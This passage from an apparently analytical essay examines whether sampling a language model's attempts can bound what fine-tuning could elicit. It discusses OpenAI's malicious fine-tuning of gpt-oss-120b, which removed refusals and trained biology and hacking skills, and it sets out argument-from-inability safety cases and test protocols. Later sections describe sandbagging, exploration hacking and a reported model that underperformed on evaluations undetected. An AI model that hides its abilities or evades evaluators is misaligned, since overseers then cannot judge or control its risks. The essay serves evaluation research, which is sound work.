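At the largest size, suppression raised the requirement about 20-fold to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The figures for filtering alone are thousands of times lower than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because predicting medical prose and answering questions are different tests. A model can pick up a field's vocabulary and style long before it learns the facts. Both studies of language models are small by current standards, so neither establishes how much data a leading model would need.

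### Does an adversary with good demonstrations need the model?

A defender of the sampling bound can reply that, in practice, an evaluator can reasonably ignore training that depends on good solutions to a dangerous task, because someone who already has those solutions is dangerous without a language model.

The reply works when the adversary wants the demonstration itself. A person who already has a complete, working procedure gains little from a model that has learned to repeat it. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that if a model can look up a hazardous fact with a search tool, the user could probably have looked it up directly.

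The argument that an adversary with demonstrations doesn't need the model is much weaker when the demonstrations come from easier or neighbouring tasks. An adversary might have solutions to harmless problems and need the model for the harmful one. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, examples from one branch of mathematics unlocked the model's ability in the others, even when each branch had its own password. In the auditing study, one worked science question raised a model's score on hacking exercises by 17 points. This kind of transfer is best documented for skills the model already had, and it may be much weaker when the model lacks the knowledge.

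The reply also assumes that the adversary is at least as skilled as the model they end up with. Models trained on Llama-7B's flawed answers did better than Llama-7B, and reinforcement learning could improve such models further. A mediocre practitioner might therefore produce a model more skilled than themselves. Even an expert may want a model, because it can work on thousands of cases at once.

Having 24,453 scientific documents does not make a person an expert in the subject, and becoming one might take years. But an adversary with those documents may not have to fine-tune a model to get help using them. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so a model with a good search tool could provide much of the same help.

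Someone who can freely use a stronger model for the dangerous task has little reason to train a weaker one on its demonstrations. If the stronger model's developer monitors or restricts its use, a private model with some of the same ability is more useful.

To rely on the reply, an evaluator would have to compare what people can do with the demonstrations alone to what they can do when they also have a model trained on them. The starting model's pass@k does not measure either of these.

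## A developer's adversarial fine-tuning before release

An evaluator can also train the model to be as dangerous as possible and then measure the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model with about 117 billion parameters. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. It is probably the fullest published attempt to measure directly what the sampling bound is meant to predict.

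### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning software, can collect data on dangerous subjects, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

The budget is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, that is $4.2 million, so the adversary could spend anywhere from a quarter of the original training cost to more than double it. The 1% allowance in Anthropic's first policy would have been about $42,000. (The seven figures describe the imagined adversary. OpenAI left estimates of what such fine-tuning costs for later.)

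The team first trained the model not to refuse, using reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with harmful requests. This brought refusals close to 0% without lowering the model's scores on general benchmarks.

The second aim was to make the model better at biology and hacking, with the reinforcement learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. For biology, the model learned to use a web browser and trained on existing question sets, expert data, and laboratory procedures with deliberate errors it had to find. For hacking, it had a command line with security software and trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver attacks a program or system to retrieve a hidden string.

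### Biology: mostly refusals and browsing

The main comparison was with o3, a leading OpenAI model at the time whose weights were never public. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Wallace and colleagues published most of their scores as charts. The model scores below come from Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary that lists the charted values. All numbers below are percentages.

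| Test | Released model | Refusals removed | Plus browsing | Plus biology training | o3 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long answers about biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Errors in published lab procedures | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Errors in unpublished lab procedures | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

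At least one value in the first row must be wrong or misplaced, because Wallace and colleagues write that the tuned model scored one point above o3 on that test. The expert figures also aren't directly comparable with each other. For instance, the 80% is the most common answer among experts, while the 36.4% is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

Most of the gain on long answers came from removing refusals, and most of the gain on hands-on knowledge came from browsing. The biology training itself added between 0.3 and 4.6 points. The team had made training data specifically to close the gap with experts on published lab procedures, but the tuned model scored only 1.7 points higher there than the released one.

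The team also tried majority voting on the hands-on questions, but it didn't help. That result is weak evidence about pass@k, because voting only works when the right answer is already the most common one. If the model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 60%, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

The tuned model averaged about the same as o3 on four external tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. According to OpenAI, SecureBio still judged the tuned model less reliable than o3 overall.

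### Hacking: almost no change

The team kept the professional-level challenges out of training and used them for the final test. The tuned model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the tuned model remained 3 percentage points below o3. In five simulated networks, where models had to carry out a whole attack, all of them scored zero without hints.

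Those zeros don't rule out a high pass@12, the score OpenAI uses for these tests. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, and 30 failures in a row on one network are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per trial. At that rate, pass@12 would be about 70%.

Wallace and colleagues suggest why training achieved so little. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. The tuned model didn't try browsing in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up helpful information in only 4%. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and dropping promising approaches too early.

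They tried several other methods. One was supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a precursor of o3. Another had the model propose several next actions at each step and pick the best. None raised the score by more than four points.

The supervised result is somewhat surprising, given how much a few good demonstrations achieved with password-locked models. The reason may be that those models had a hidden skill to recover and this one didn't. But the team investigated supervised fine-tuning only briefly, so demonstrations might still help.

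### What the scores imply for the sampling bound

Testing the bound directly requires the untuned model's many-attempt score and the tuned model's single-attempt score on the same tasks. Wallace and colleagues don't report that pair in their text. They give single-attempt or majority-vote scores for biology before and after training, with no pass@k for the untuned model, and pass@12 for hacking before and after.

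The hacking scores allow an indirect check, because a model's single-attempt rate can never exceed its own pass@12. The tuned model's pass@12 was within the margin of error of the untuned model's. So on the professional challenges, the tuned model's average single-attempt rate was at most a few points above the untuned model's pass@12, and very probably well below it. The benchmark version of the bound therefore almost certainly held at k = 12. The single-task version remains untested, because testing it requires results for each challenge.

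The bound probably held in biology as well, since the gains from training were small once the model had stopped refusing. This isn't certain, because the untuned model might always have found the errors in 22.5% of the published procedures and never in the rest. Its pass@k would then be 22.5% for every k, below the tuned model's 28.2%.

Pass@12 is also a poor measure of what reinforcement learning did. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and estimated pass@12 from the results, so a challenge solved in 2 of 16 runs scores 95%. If training had made the model solve it in all 16, an eightfold gain in reliability, the score would have risen by only 5 points. The nearly unchanged results are therefore good evidence that training did not expand the set of challenges the model could solve, but much weaker evidence that it did not make the model more reliable on challenges it could already solve. The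 number of successes on each challenge before and after training would have shown whether reliability improved.

Wallace and colleagues also estimated how many attempts it would take to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They fitted the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

in which α describes how quickly further attempts lose value. If α is 0.5, for example, 367 attempts count as about 19. Their fit gave 367 attempts.

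The paper explains α as correlation between attempts. But separate runs of the same challenge are independent, so the curve more likely flattens because some challenges are much harder than others. The formula also assumes that pass@k approaches 100%, which is false if the model can't solve some challenges at all. And if the fit used only the 16 runs per challenge, it extrapolates more than twentyfold beyond the data. For these reasons, the true number could be far from 367.

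Taken at face value, the estimate shows how loose a bound with a large k can be. The tuned and untuned models had similar pass@12 scores, so their curves may be similar at larger k too. If so, a sampling bound at k = 367 would have set the upper limit on a tuned model's single-attempt success rate on professional challenges at 75%. OpenAI's actual training produced a rate far below that limit.

### A starting model that had already been trained and that refused

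The results are hard to apply to other models, partly because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-120b extensively with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming, science and tool use. Wallace and colleagues therefore expected only targeted improvements from further training of this kind.

In most of the comparisons by Yue and colleagues, training began from base models that solved many problems rarely and few reliably, so sharpening could improve their reliability a lot. The earlier training of gpt-oss-120b may already have made much of that improvement, so a small gain from fine-tuning it doesn't show that a seven-figure budget would achieve as little with a base model.

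The 367-attempt estimate casts doubt on that explanation for hacking. If the estimate is roughly right, the model could still solve many professional challenges on rare occasions, and sharpening works by making such rare successes more frequent. Perhaps the 264 training challenges were too few, or too different from the professional ones, to make those successes common. Keeping the test challenges out of training is the right way to measure general skill, but it underestimates what an adversary with one particular target could achieve.

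The other feature is that the released model refused to answer the long biology questions, so it scored zero on them. A bound based on that score would have been too low by more than 60 points, even before any training in biology.

This type of error may grow with model size. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and measured dangerous abilities before and after. The difference was greater in larger models.

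Testers can instead score a model only on the questions it answers. In one set of biology tests, SecureBio found that two leading models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some datasets but did very well on the questions they answered. This correction is sensible, but it assumes that the refused questions are about as difficult as the others. If a model mainly refuses the most advanced questions, the corrected score will be too high. Training the model not to refuse makes this assumption unnecessary.

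### Tests of newer models

Some tests from 2026 cover parts of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version that does not refuse. Testing the railfree version corresponds to the first half of the gpt-oss experiment. It removes the false zeros caused by refusals, but it doesn't measure what training in biology would add.

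The security company Irregular tested the same model's hacking skills under conditions meant to bring out its full ability, and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model solved 7 of 11 long attack scenarios at least once, along with 19 of 197 challenges in a harder set. It also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in several real systems.

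These tests differ from the simulated networks on which every model scored zero in 2025, so the scores can't be compared directly. But they suggest that the gpt-oss results are out of date as a guide to leading models. Counting scenarios solved "at least once" also gives a many-attempt score, so an adversary who fine-tuned such a model would start with successes to reinforce on most of the long scenarios, whereas gpt-oss-120b had none on the simulated networks.

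A developer's ordinary specialist models are another source of evidence. OpenAI ran some of the same biology tests on GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences, and it scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI expected this because it had not trained the specialist model on virology or on creating biological threats. Training in a broad field therefore does not necessarily improve the dangerous skills within it, though an adversary would train on those skills directly.

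### One team's best effort

Wallace and colleagues set out to estimate the worst case, but a training run can only establish a lower bound. A tuned model that succeeds at a dangerous task shows that an adversary can reach that level, while a failure shows only that one team did not reach it with the data, methods and time it had. OpenAI's model card similarly describes its hacking scores as probable lower bounds, because better tools or elicitation could raise them substantially.

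The team named several things it had not done. Its training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The model worked with basic tools, although other researchers had improved hacking agents by dividing the work among several. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and the team did not try to add it back. An adversary could try each of these at any time after the weights are published.

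METR (2025) reviewed the method as an outside party under a nondisclosure agreement and was limited to recommendations that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted. The adopted ones led to more training data on finding errors in procedures and to clearer reporting of refusals. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider better-funded actors, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights.

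METR also asked for clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close the tuned model came to those thresholds, or how many more points would have changed the decision to release the model.

The comparison with o3 doesn't fully make up for this, because it depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. An independent commentary, *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, put the chance that gpt-oss-120b would in retrospect meet the "High" level for biology at about 25%, compared with 35% for o3. These are one person's guesses, but large enough to matter for weights that OpenAI can't recall.

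## What safety cases and test protocols can rest on sampling results

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. One common form is the argument from inability, in which a developer claims it can release a model because nobody could get the model to do the dangerous task. OpenAI's decision to publish gpt-oss-120b relied partly on an argument like this, backed by an expensive training experiment. An evaluator who has only samples from the starting model needs more assumptions to reach the same conclusion.

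### An argument from inability in five claims

Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. The test tasks stand for the harm. A model that could seriously help an attacker would succeed at one or more of them in at least a share r of single attempts.
2. The samples measure the model's skill. On every task, p is below a stated limit, even when the model doesn't refuse and has the prompts, tools and time an attacker would give it.
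3. The adversary's training methods, data and budget stay within stated limits for a stated period.
4. Within those limits, training can't raise a p that low to a single-attempt success rate above some value q.
5. The value q is far enough below r to cover errors in the other claims.

Claim 4 is the budget version of the sampling bound. The evidence bears on the claims very unevenly:

| Claim | What supports it | What breaks it |
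|---|---|---|
| 1. Tasks stand for the harm | Tasks that experts modelled on real attacks | Stand-ins chosen because they are easy to grade |
| 2. Samples measure the skill | Long runs of failures by a version that doesn't refuse | Short turn limits, weak prompts, faulty graders, hidden passwords |
| 3. The adversary has limits | A developer that runs all fine-tuning on its own machines | Published or stolen weights, better teacher models |
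| 4. Training can't lift p above q | Average results of ordinary mathematics training; worst-case theorems on outcome rewards | Gemma's jump from 0 to 749 successes on a box-moving task; partial credit on factory puzzles; demonstrations |
| 5. The margin is large enough | The small gains from training gpt-oss-120b once it had stopped refusing | New tools or scaffolding that multiply a score |

Small doubts about the claims in this chain add up. If an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the five claims, and the chances of error are independent, they should be only 59% sure that all five are true.

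Most research on the sampling bound concerns claim 4, but claim 1 can fail just as easily. A model that scores zero on the complete task still gives an attacker serious help if it can write the hardest part of the attack and a person can do the rest.

### Why a success is stronger evidence than a failure

If a model has a high pass@k on a well-graded task, an adversary could probably train it to succeed reliably. If 1% of attempts succeed, a training run of 10,000 attempts would yield about 100 successes to reinforce. The film-quotation experiment showed that a short run doesn't always work, but a cautious evaluator should assume that it will.

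A low pass@k is much weaker evidence that training would fail. The success rate might be too low for the test to detect, or the adversary might train the model with easier tasks, partial credit or demonstrations.

Some invented figures show how much more a success can change an estimate than a run of failures. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an adversary could train a model to do a task reliably, and that half of all trainable tasks would show at least one success in 1,000 samples, compared with 2% of untrainable ones. A verified success then raises the evaluator's estimate from 20% to 86%. A thousand failures lower it only to 11%, because half of trainable tasks would also show no successes.

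The evaluator can improve on this by adding tests that detect more of the trainable tasks. If the full set detected 95% of them and gave false alarms on 10% of the others, passing every test would lower the 20% to about 1.4%. Nobody has measured these detection rates for dangerous tasks, so an evaluator has to estimate them from harmless ones.

### Human attackers and models that underperform

Josh Clymer's essay for Redwood Research describes human-bounding elicitation, in which a red team stands in for attackers, and generalization-bounding elicitation. The latter estimates how dangerous the model's own behaviour might become on inputs in real use that its testers never tried.

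The sampling bound is meant to cover human attackers, and it assumes that the failed samples were real attempts. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms violates that assumption, much as the password-locked models did.

Training may not reveal the problem either. Clymer describes exploration hacking, in which a model avoids promising approaches during reinforcement learning, so that training never finds a success to reinforce. An evaluator would see the same flat curve as when successes are too rare for training to find. Clymer suggests that people propose specific strategies and check whether the model carries them out competently.

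He also points out that a model would have difficulty sandbagging. If it deliberately fails only a few tasks, its scores on them will look odd next to its other results, and if it fails many, ordinary training is likely to remove the behaviour. An evaluator can check for the first case by also testing harmless tasks of similar difficulty. It would be suspicious if the model regularly succeeded on those but failed the dangerous task a thousand times.

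When he wrote the essay, Clymer thought that models couldn't yet sandbag in such a targeted way, but that judgement now looks out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform on evaluations without being detected when OpenAI's testers pushed it to evade monitoring. The card also reports better alignment than in the previous model, so this is evidence of what Astra can do under pressure, not of how it normally behaves.

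Clymer's approach to future attackers is directly relevant to claim 3. No red team can represent all of them, but a developer can divide the future into short periods, test the model in each one with the best methods available at the time, and respond if the results get worse.

This works only while the weights stay on the developer's servers, since nobody can recall published copies. For a hosted model, claim 3 has to hold until the next test, which might be three months away, but for published weights it has to hold for as long as the model is useful to attackers.

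### Sorting failures before counting them

METR's 2024 guidelines on elicitation sort failures into three kinds to help decide which ones show a lack of skill. Spurious failures, such as refusals or software bugs, have a simple fix that works on nearly all tasks. Real failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

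Under the guidelines, the evaluator first works on development tasks and then scores the model on separate test tasks. The evaluator must repair spurious failures on the test tasks, patch over them or count them as successes. The evaluator tries to fix real failures on the development tasks but does not fix any that remain on the test tasks. The evaluator may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

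This sorting can change a measured p greatly. Suppose an agent fails a programming task 1,000 times, and in 200 of those attempts it submits a nearly finished program without running it, even though it has plenty of tokens left. METR lists submitting unchecked work as a spurious failure. Counting those 200 attempts as successes would raise p from zero to 20%.

The guidelines also describe how to tell spurious failures from real ones. A spurious failure tends to recur in the same direction, and an attentive person without expert knowledge can spot it. If an agent always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, a small amount of training will probably correct it. If its estimates are wrong in both directions, the failure is more likely to be real.

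For the failures that remain, METR relied on a safety margin. The evaluators had to declare that they knew of no easy way to greatly improve the model's performance, and that the margin covered what further elicitation might add. Ideally, a second team would later try to beat the evaluators' score. METR described its advice as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

Developers' own frameworks now address many of the same issues. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies that had published one. A November 2025 framework document on METR's website (METR, 2025) calls for testing at set points, state-of-the-art elicitation and safety margins.

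### Whether an evaluation can set an upper bound

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't set upper bounds on a model's capabilities. They say failures can't prove a model lacks a capability, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited everything. In their Project Naptime example, better scaffolding raised the score from 5% to 71%, and to 100% with several attempts.

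They add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a task might still complete the whole task, because it could learn enough from the instructions and documents in its prompt while it works. Component tests therefore can't provide the missing proof either.

One reply is that a safety case about misuse needs a much weaker bound. Barnett and Thiergart themselves write that, for misuse, evaluators only have to consider what people can elicit. They accept that evaluators who are better at elicitation than the attackers could in principle assess this risk. A developer has an advantage over outsiders because it can fine-tune the model and use versions without safety training. But this advantage mostly disappears if the weights leak, and it may never have existed against a government.

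AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI for treating elicitation results as a lower bound, arguing that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. The criticism has some merit, since a developer that releases a model because it scored below a threshold is in practice relying on an upper bound, even if it calls the score a lower bound.

The objection is strongest against claim 4. Sampling can't bound what an untried training method would elicit, and the counterexamples from controlled experiments show that methods already in use can exceed the bound. The objection is weaker against claim 2, because 10,000 independent failures put a statistical upper limit on p for a fixed model, prompt and set of tools. Even when sampling can't establish an upper bound, it still provides evidence, and a thousand failures should lower an evaluator's estimate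 of the risk somewhat.

### Forty tasks with 1,000 samples each

Suppose a developer tests a hosted model on 40 hacking tasks, with 1,000 attempts at each. The developer uses a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and a program confirms each success. The model never succeeds on 35 of the tasks. On the other five, it succeeds 1, 1, 12, 90 and 400 times.

A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 on a task is about equally likely to solve it once or never in 1,000 attempts (37% each). So a couple of the 35 tasks that the model never solved may well be no harder than the two it solved once.

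What the developer can claim depends on the adversary:

| Adversary | The five tasks with successes | The 35 tasks without |
|---|---|---|
| Only removes refusals | Succeeds in roughly 0.1% to 40% of attempts | p is at most 0.65% on every task, with the tested prompts and tools |
| Uses outcome rewards | Assume reliable success | No useful limit from the samples alone |
| Adds curricula or process rewards | Assume reliable success | No limit; assume reliable success where the model can do every step |
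| Has demonstrations | Assume reliable success | No limit; the case depends on who has the demonstrations |

The first adversary adds no skill, so the measured p applies directly. Its 95% upper limit is 0.30% for a single task and 0.65% for all 35 at once. The limit for all 35 is higher because testing more tasks raises the chance that at least one run of failures is misleading.

Whether 0.65% is low enough depends on the attack. If a failed attempt alerts the victim, the attacker may get only one try. If the attacker can practise on a copy of the target, 100 attempts at a task with that success rate would give a 48% chance of at least one success. A prompt that made success ten times as likely would raise the rate to 6.5%.

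An adversary with outcome rewards can sample more than the evaluator did. After a thousand failures with no successes, the evaluator can be 95% confident that 17 more attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing a success. The evaluator can conclude almost nothing about a training run of 1.6 million attempts, so sampling alone can't bound what a well-funded adversary could elicit.

Bounding the average score across the benchmark doesn't help much either. The starting model's estimated average pass@1000 is 12.5% (5 of 40 tasks), so a tuned model that mastered five of the unsolved tasks and nothing else would still be within the bound.

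To account for fine-tuning that uses curricula or process rewards, the developer needs to know why the attempts failed. Suppose further tests show that, for 12 of the 35 tasks, the model can do each step at least half the time. The developer should treat those 12 like the five solved tasks. Another 15 each contain one step that the model never completes, and the remaining eight are hard to divide into steps.

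For the 15 blocked tasks, the developer can identify what an adversary would have to find or supply. This helps the developer decide which information to protect, but it doesn't set a limit on q, because the adversary might find easier versions of the blocked step to train on.

If an adversary can train on demonstrations, the samples support no claim about what training can elicit. The developer has to argue instead that few people have good demonstrations, that those people gain little from the model, or that the developer can keep such data out of its fine-tuning service. This argument already fails for the five solved tasks, because the model's 504 successes are correct solutions that an adversary could reproduce and train on.

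### A test protocol in order

An evaluator should begin by writing down the five claims, including r and the adversary's budget, because a threshold chosen after seeing the scores is too easy to pass.

The evaluator starts with sampling because it is simple and can settle some tasks quickly. Using a version of the model that doesn't refuse, the evaluator tries several prompts, temperatures and turn limits on development tasks and keeps the settings with the highest success rates. Each test task can start with 100 attempts. Once a task has several verified successes, the evaluator can stop sampling it and treat it as trainable, which leaves more of the budget for tasks with no successes. The test set should also include easier tasks related to the dangerous ones, since training can start from those.

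This may be expensive even with early stopping. The UK AI Security Institute paid $10 per attempt for long hacking runs. At that price, all 40,000 attempts in the example would cost $400,000.

For the unsolved tasks, the next step is to test component skills and partial solutions. Qu recommends getting the correct steps from a source other than the tuned model, such as a person, a stronger model or a program. The evaluator should also consider several ways of dividing up the task. Before training begins, the evaluator should record which tasks look trainable, because it is tempting to find a reason for the result afterwards.

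Testing steps separately also allows more attempts at each step on the same budget. If one step costs a twentieth as much to attempt as the whole task, the budget for 1,000 full attempts covers 20,000 attempts at that step. If all 20,000 failed, that would put the model's success rate on the step below about 1 in 6,700 when it starts from correct earlier work.

Then the evaluator fine-tunes the model on a few good demonstrations, perhaps one to sixteen, and tests it on other tasks. Experiments with password-locked models suggest that this can expose a skill that sampling missed. If scores rise sharply, the evaluator takes the tuned model as the new starting model and samples it again. If they don't rise, the model may still lack knowledge that a much larger training set could supply.

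A calibrating training run provides the most direct evidence for claim 4. The evaluator collects harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones in length, tools and grading, and on which the model also failed 1,000 times. The evaluator then trains the model on these tasks, using the adversary's assumed methods and budget, and counts the tasks on which the model reaches a success rate of r.

If none of 30 such harmless tasks reaches r, the 95% upper limit on the share that would is still 9.5%, or about three of the 35 dangerous tasks. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 harmless tasks, none of which reaches r. If three of the 30 do reach r, the developer should expect three or four of the 35 dangerous tasks to be trainable, and can't rule out eight. These figures assume that the harmless tasks are a fair sample of tasks like the dangerous ones, which is hard to check.

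The run should include some tasks on which training is known to work. If the model doesn't improve on those, the run is faulty and isn't evidence of inability. The evaluator should also repeat the run with different random seeds and keep training through long plateaus like the one in the Manufactoria experiment.

The margin then has to cover whatever these tests missed. One option is a multiplier. In the scaffolding example, the success rate rose from 5% to 71%, about fourteenfold, so a tenfold margin would have been too small. But multiplying the 0.65% limit by 14 already raises it to about 9%, without accounting for any training of the weights. Evaluators who want a large multiplier therefore need far more than 1,000 samples per task.

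The developer could also act earlier, when the model can finish a dangerous task after being given the first half of a solution. Barnett and Thiergart warn that early signs and dangerous skills may appear together, for instance when one new elicitation method brings out both. Monitoring several different early signs is probably safer than relying on one, though they could all fail for the same reason.

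Finally, the developer should decide in advance what would trigger a new test. Obvious triggers are a new training method, much better scaffolding, a stronger public model that could act as a teacher, a confirmed success in real use, and a fixed date. The developer should also reassess before opening a fine-tuning service or publishing the weights, because either changes who the adversary is.

### What developers do about repeated attempts and fine-tuning

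OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, which is close to the view that a test can't set an upper bound. OpenAI tries to approximate a capable attacker by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding. The framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what to add if OpenAI plans to release the weights. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach.

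In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, a former OpenAI employee wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was limited public evidence that it had done so. The gpt-oss experiment is one clear case in which OpenAI did such testing.

In the system card for Astra, a hosted model, OpenAI reports trying various elicitation methods in its capability tests, including prompting and scaffolding, and warns that fine-tuning or longer attempts could bring out more capability. This is consistent with reserving fine-tuning for models whose weights it will release. The published scores may therefore understate what the model could do if someone stole the weights and trained it further.

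OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some biology tests to get a cautious upper estimate. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63% to 90%, above OpenAI's 80% warning level. The adjustment corrects only for refusals and can't show what the model would score after training in biology.

The card reports some scores over repeated attempts, but the attempts are few. On a test of analysing software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test credits anything the model achieves in any of five attempts. Such scores can show that a model has an ability, but they are much less useful for showing that it lacks one, since four failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 53%.

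A score of zero needs an explanation. For example, Astra scored 0.0% on a test of choosing which designed proteins would bind to a target, and so did a version of it that doesn't refuse, although the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra could be worse at this task, but a problem with the prompt or the answer format is at least as plausible. OpenAI is retiring the test because of other flaws it found.

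Time limits mattered too. An evaluator who stopped every attempt after a day would have recorded a failure in a supervised trial where Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release, which had more protections.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI has already given up its argument from inability. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework. Four weeks later, the system card confirmed that Astra had. OpenAI was right to act once it could no longer show inability, without waiting for proof of ability.

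The card's other claims about what Astra can't do are more contentious. OpenAI reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A commentary on LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, calls OpenAI's confidence about this unjustified. Like the dispute over pass@k, this one is about how much a failure to observe something can prove.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains an explicit argument from inability. If a model hasn't reached any of the framework's capability levels, Google DeepMind treats its risk as acceptable, because the model should lack the skills needed to contribute substantially to severe harm. To allow for error, the company sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before the dangerous level. It can test more often or move the thresholds if progress speeds up.

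The framework also calls for conservative evaluations because other people may put much more effort into elicitation than Google DeepMind puts into testing. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to speed up the work with its models, so it also uses its own progress as evidence. This assumes that the developer's own efforts bound what others could elicit, which seems more convincing for AI research than it would for weapons or hacking.

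Anthropic has moved away from fixed tests such as the one-in-ten rule in its 2023 policy. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it can't specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, which should cover stolen or modified weights for the more serious biological threats. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them alone.

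Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, with its evidence on capabilities and its reasoning about the remaining risk. This schedule is consistent with retesting a hosted model at intervals. The reports also give outside reviewers more to examine than a pass or fail result, provided they state how many attempts the model had and what training the testers tried.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has published relevant measurements in its hacking studies and in its researchers' blind test of sandbagging. The blind test produced false alarms, so a regulator that adopted its method of training on single demonstrations would need a rule for how large a rise in score should prompt action.
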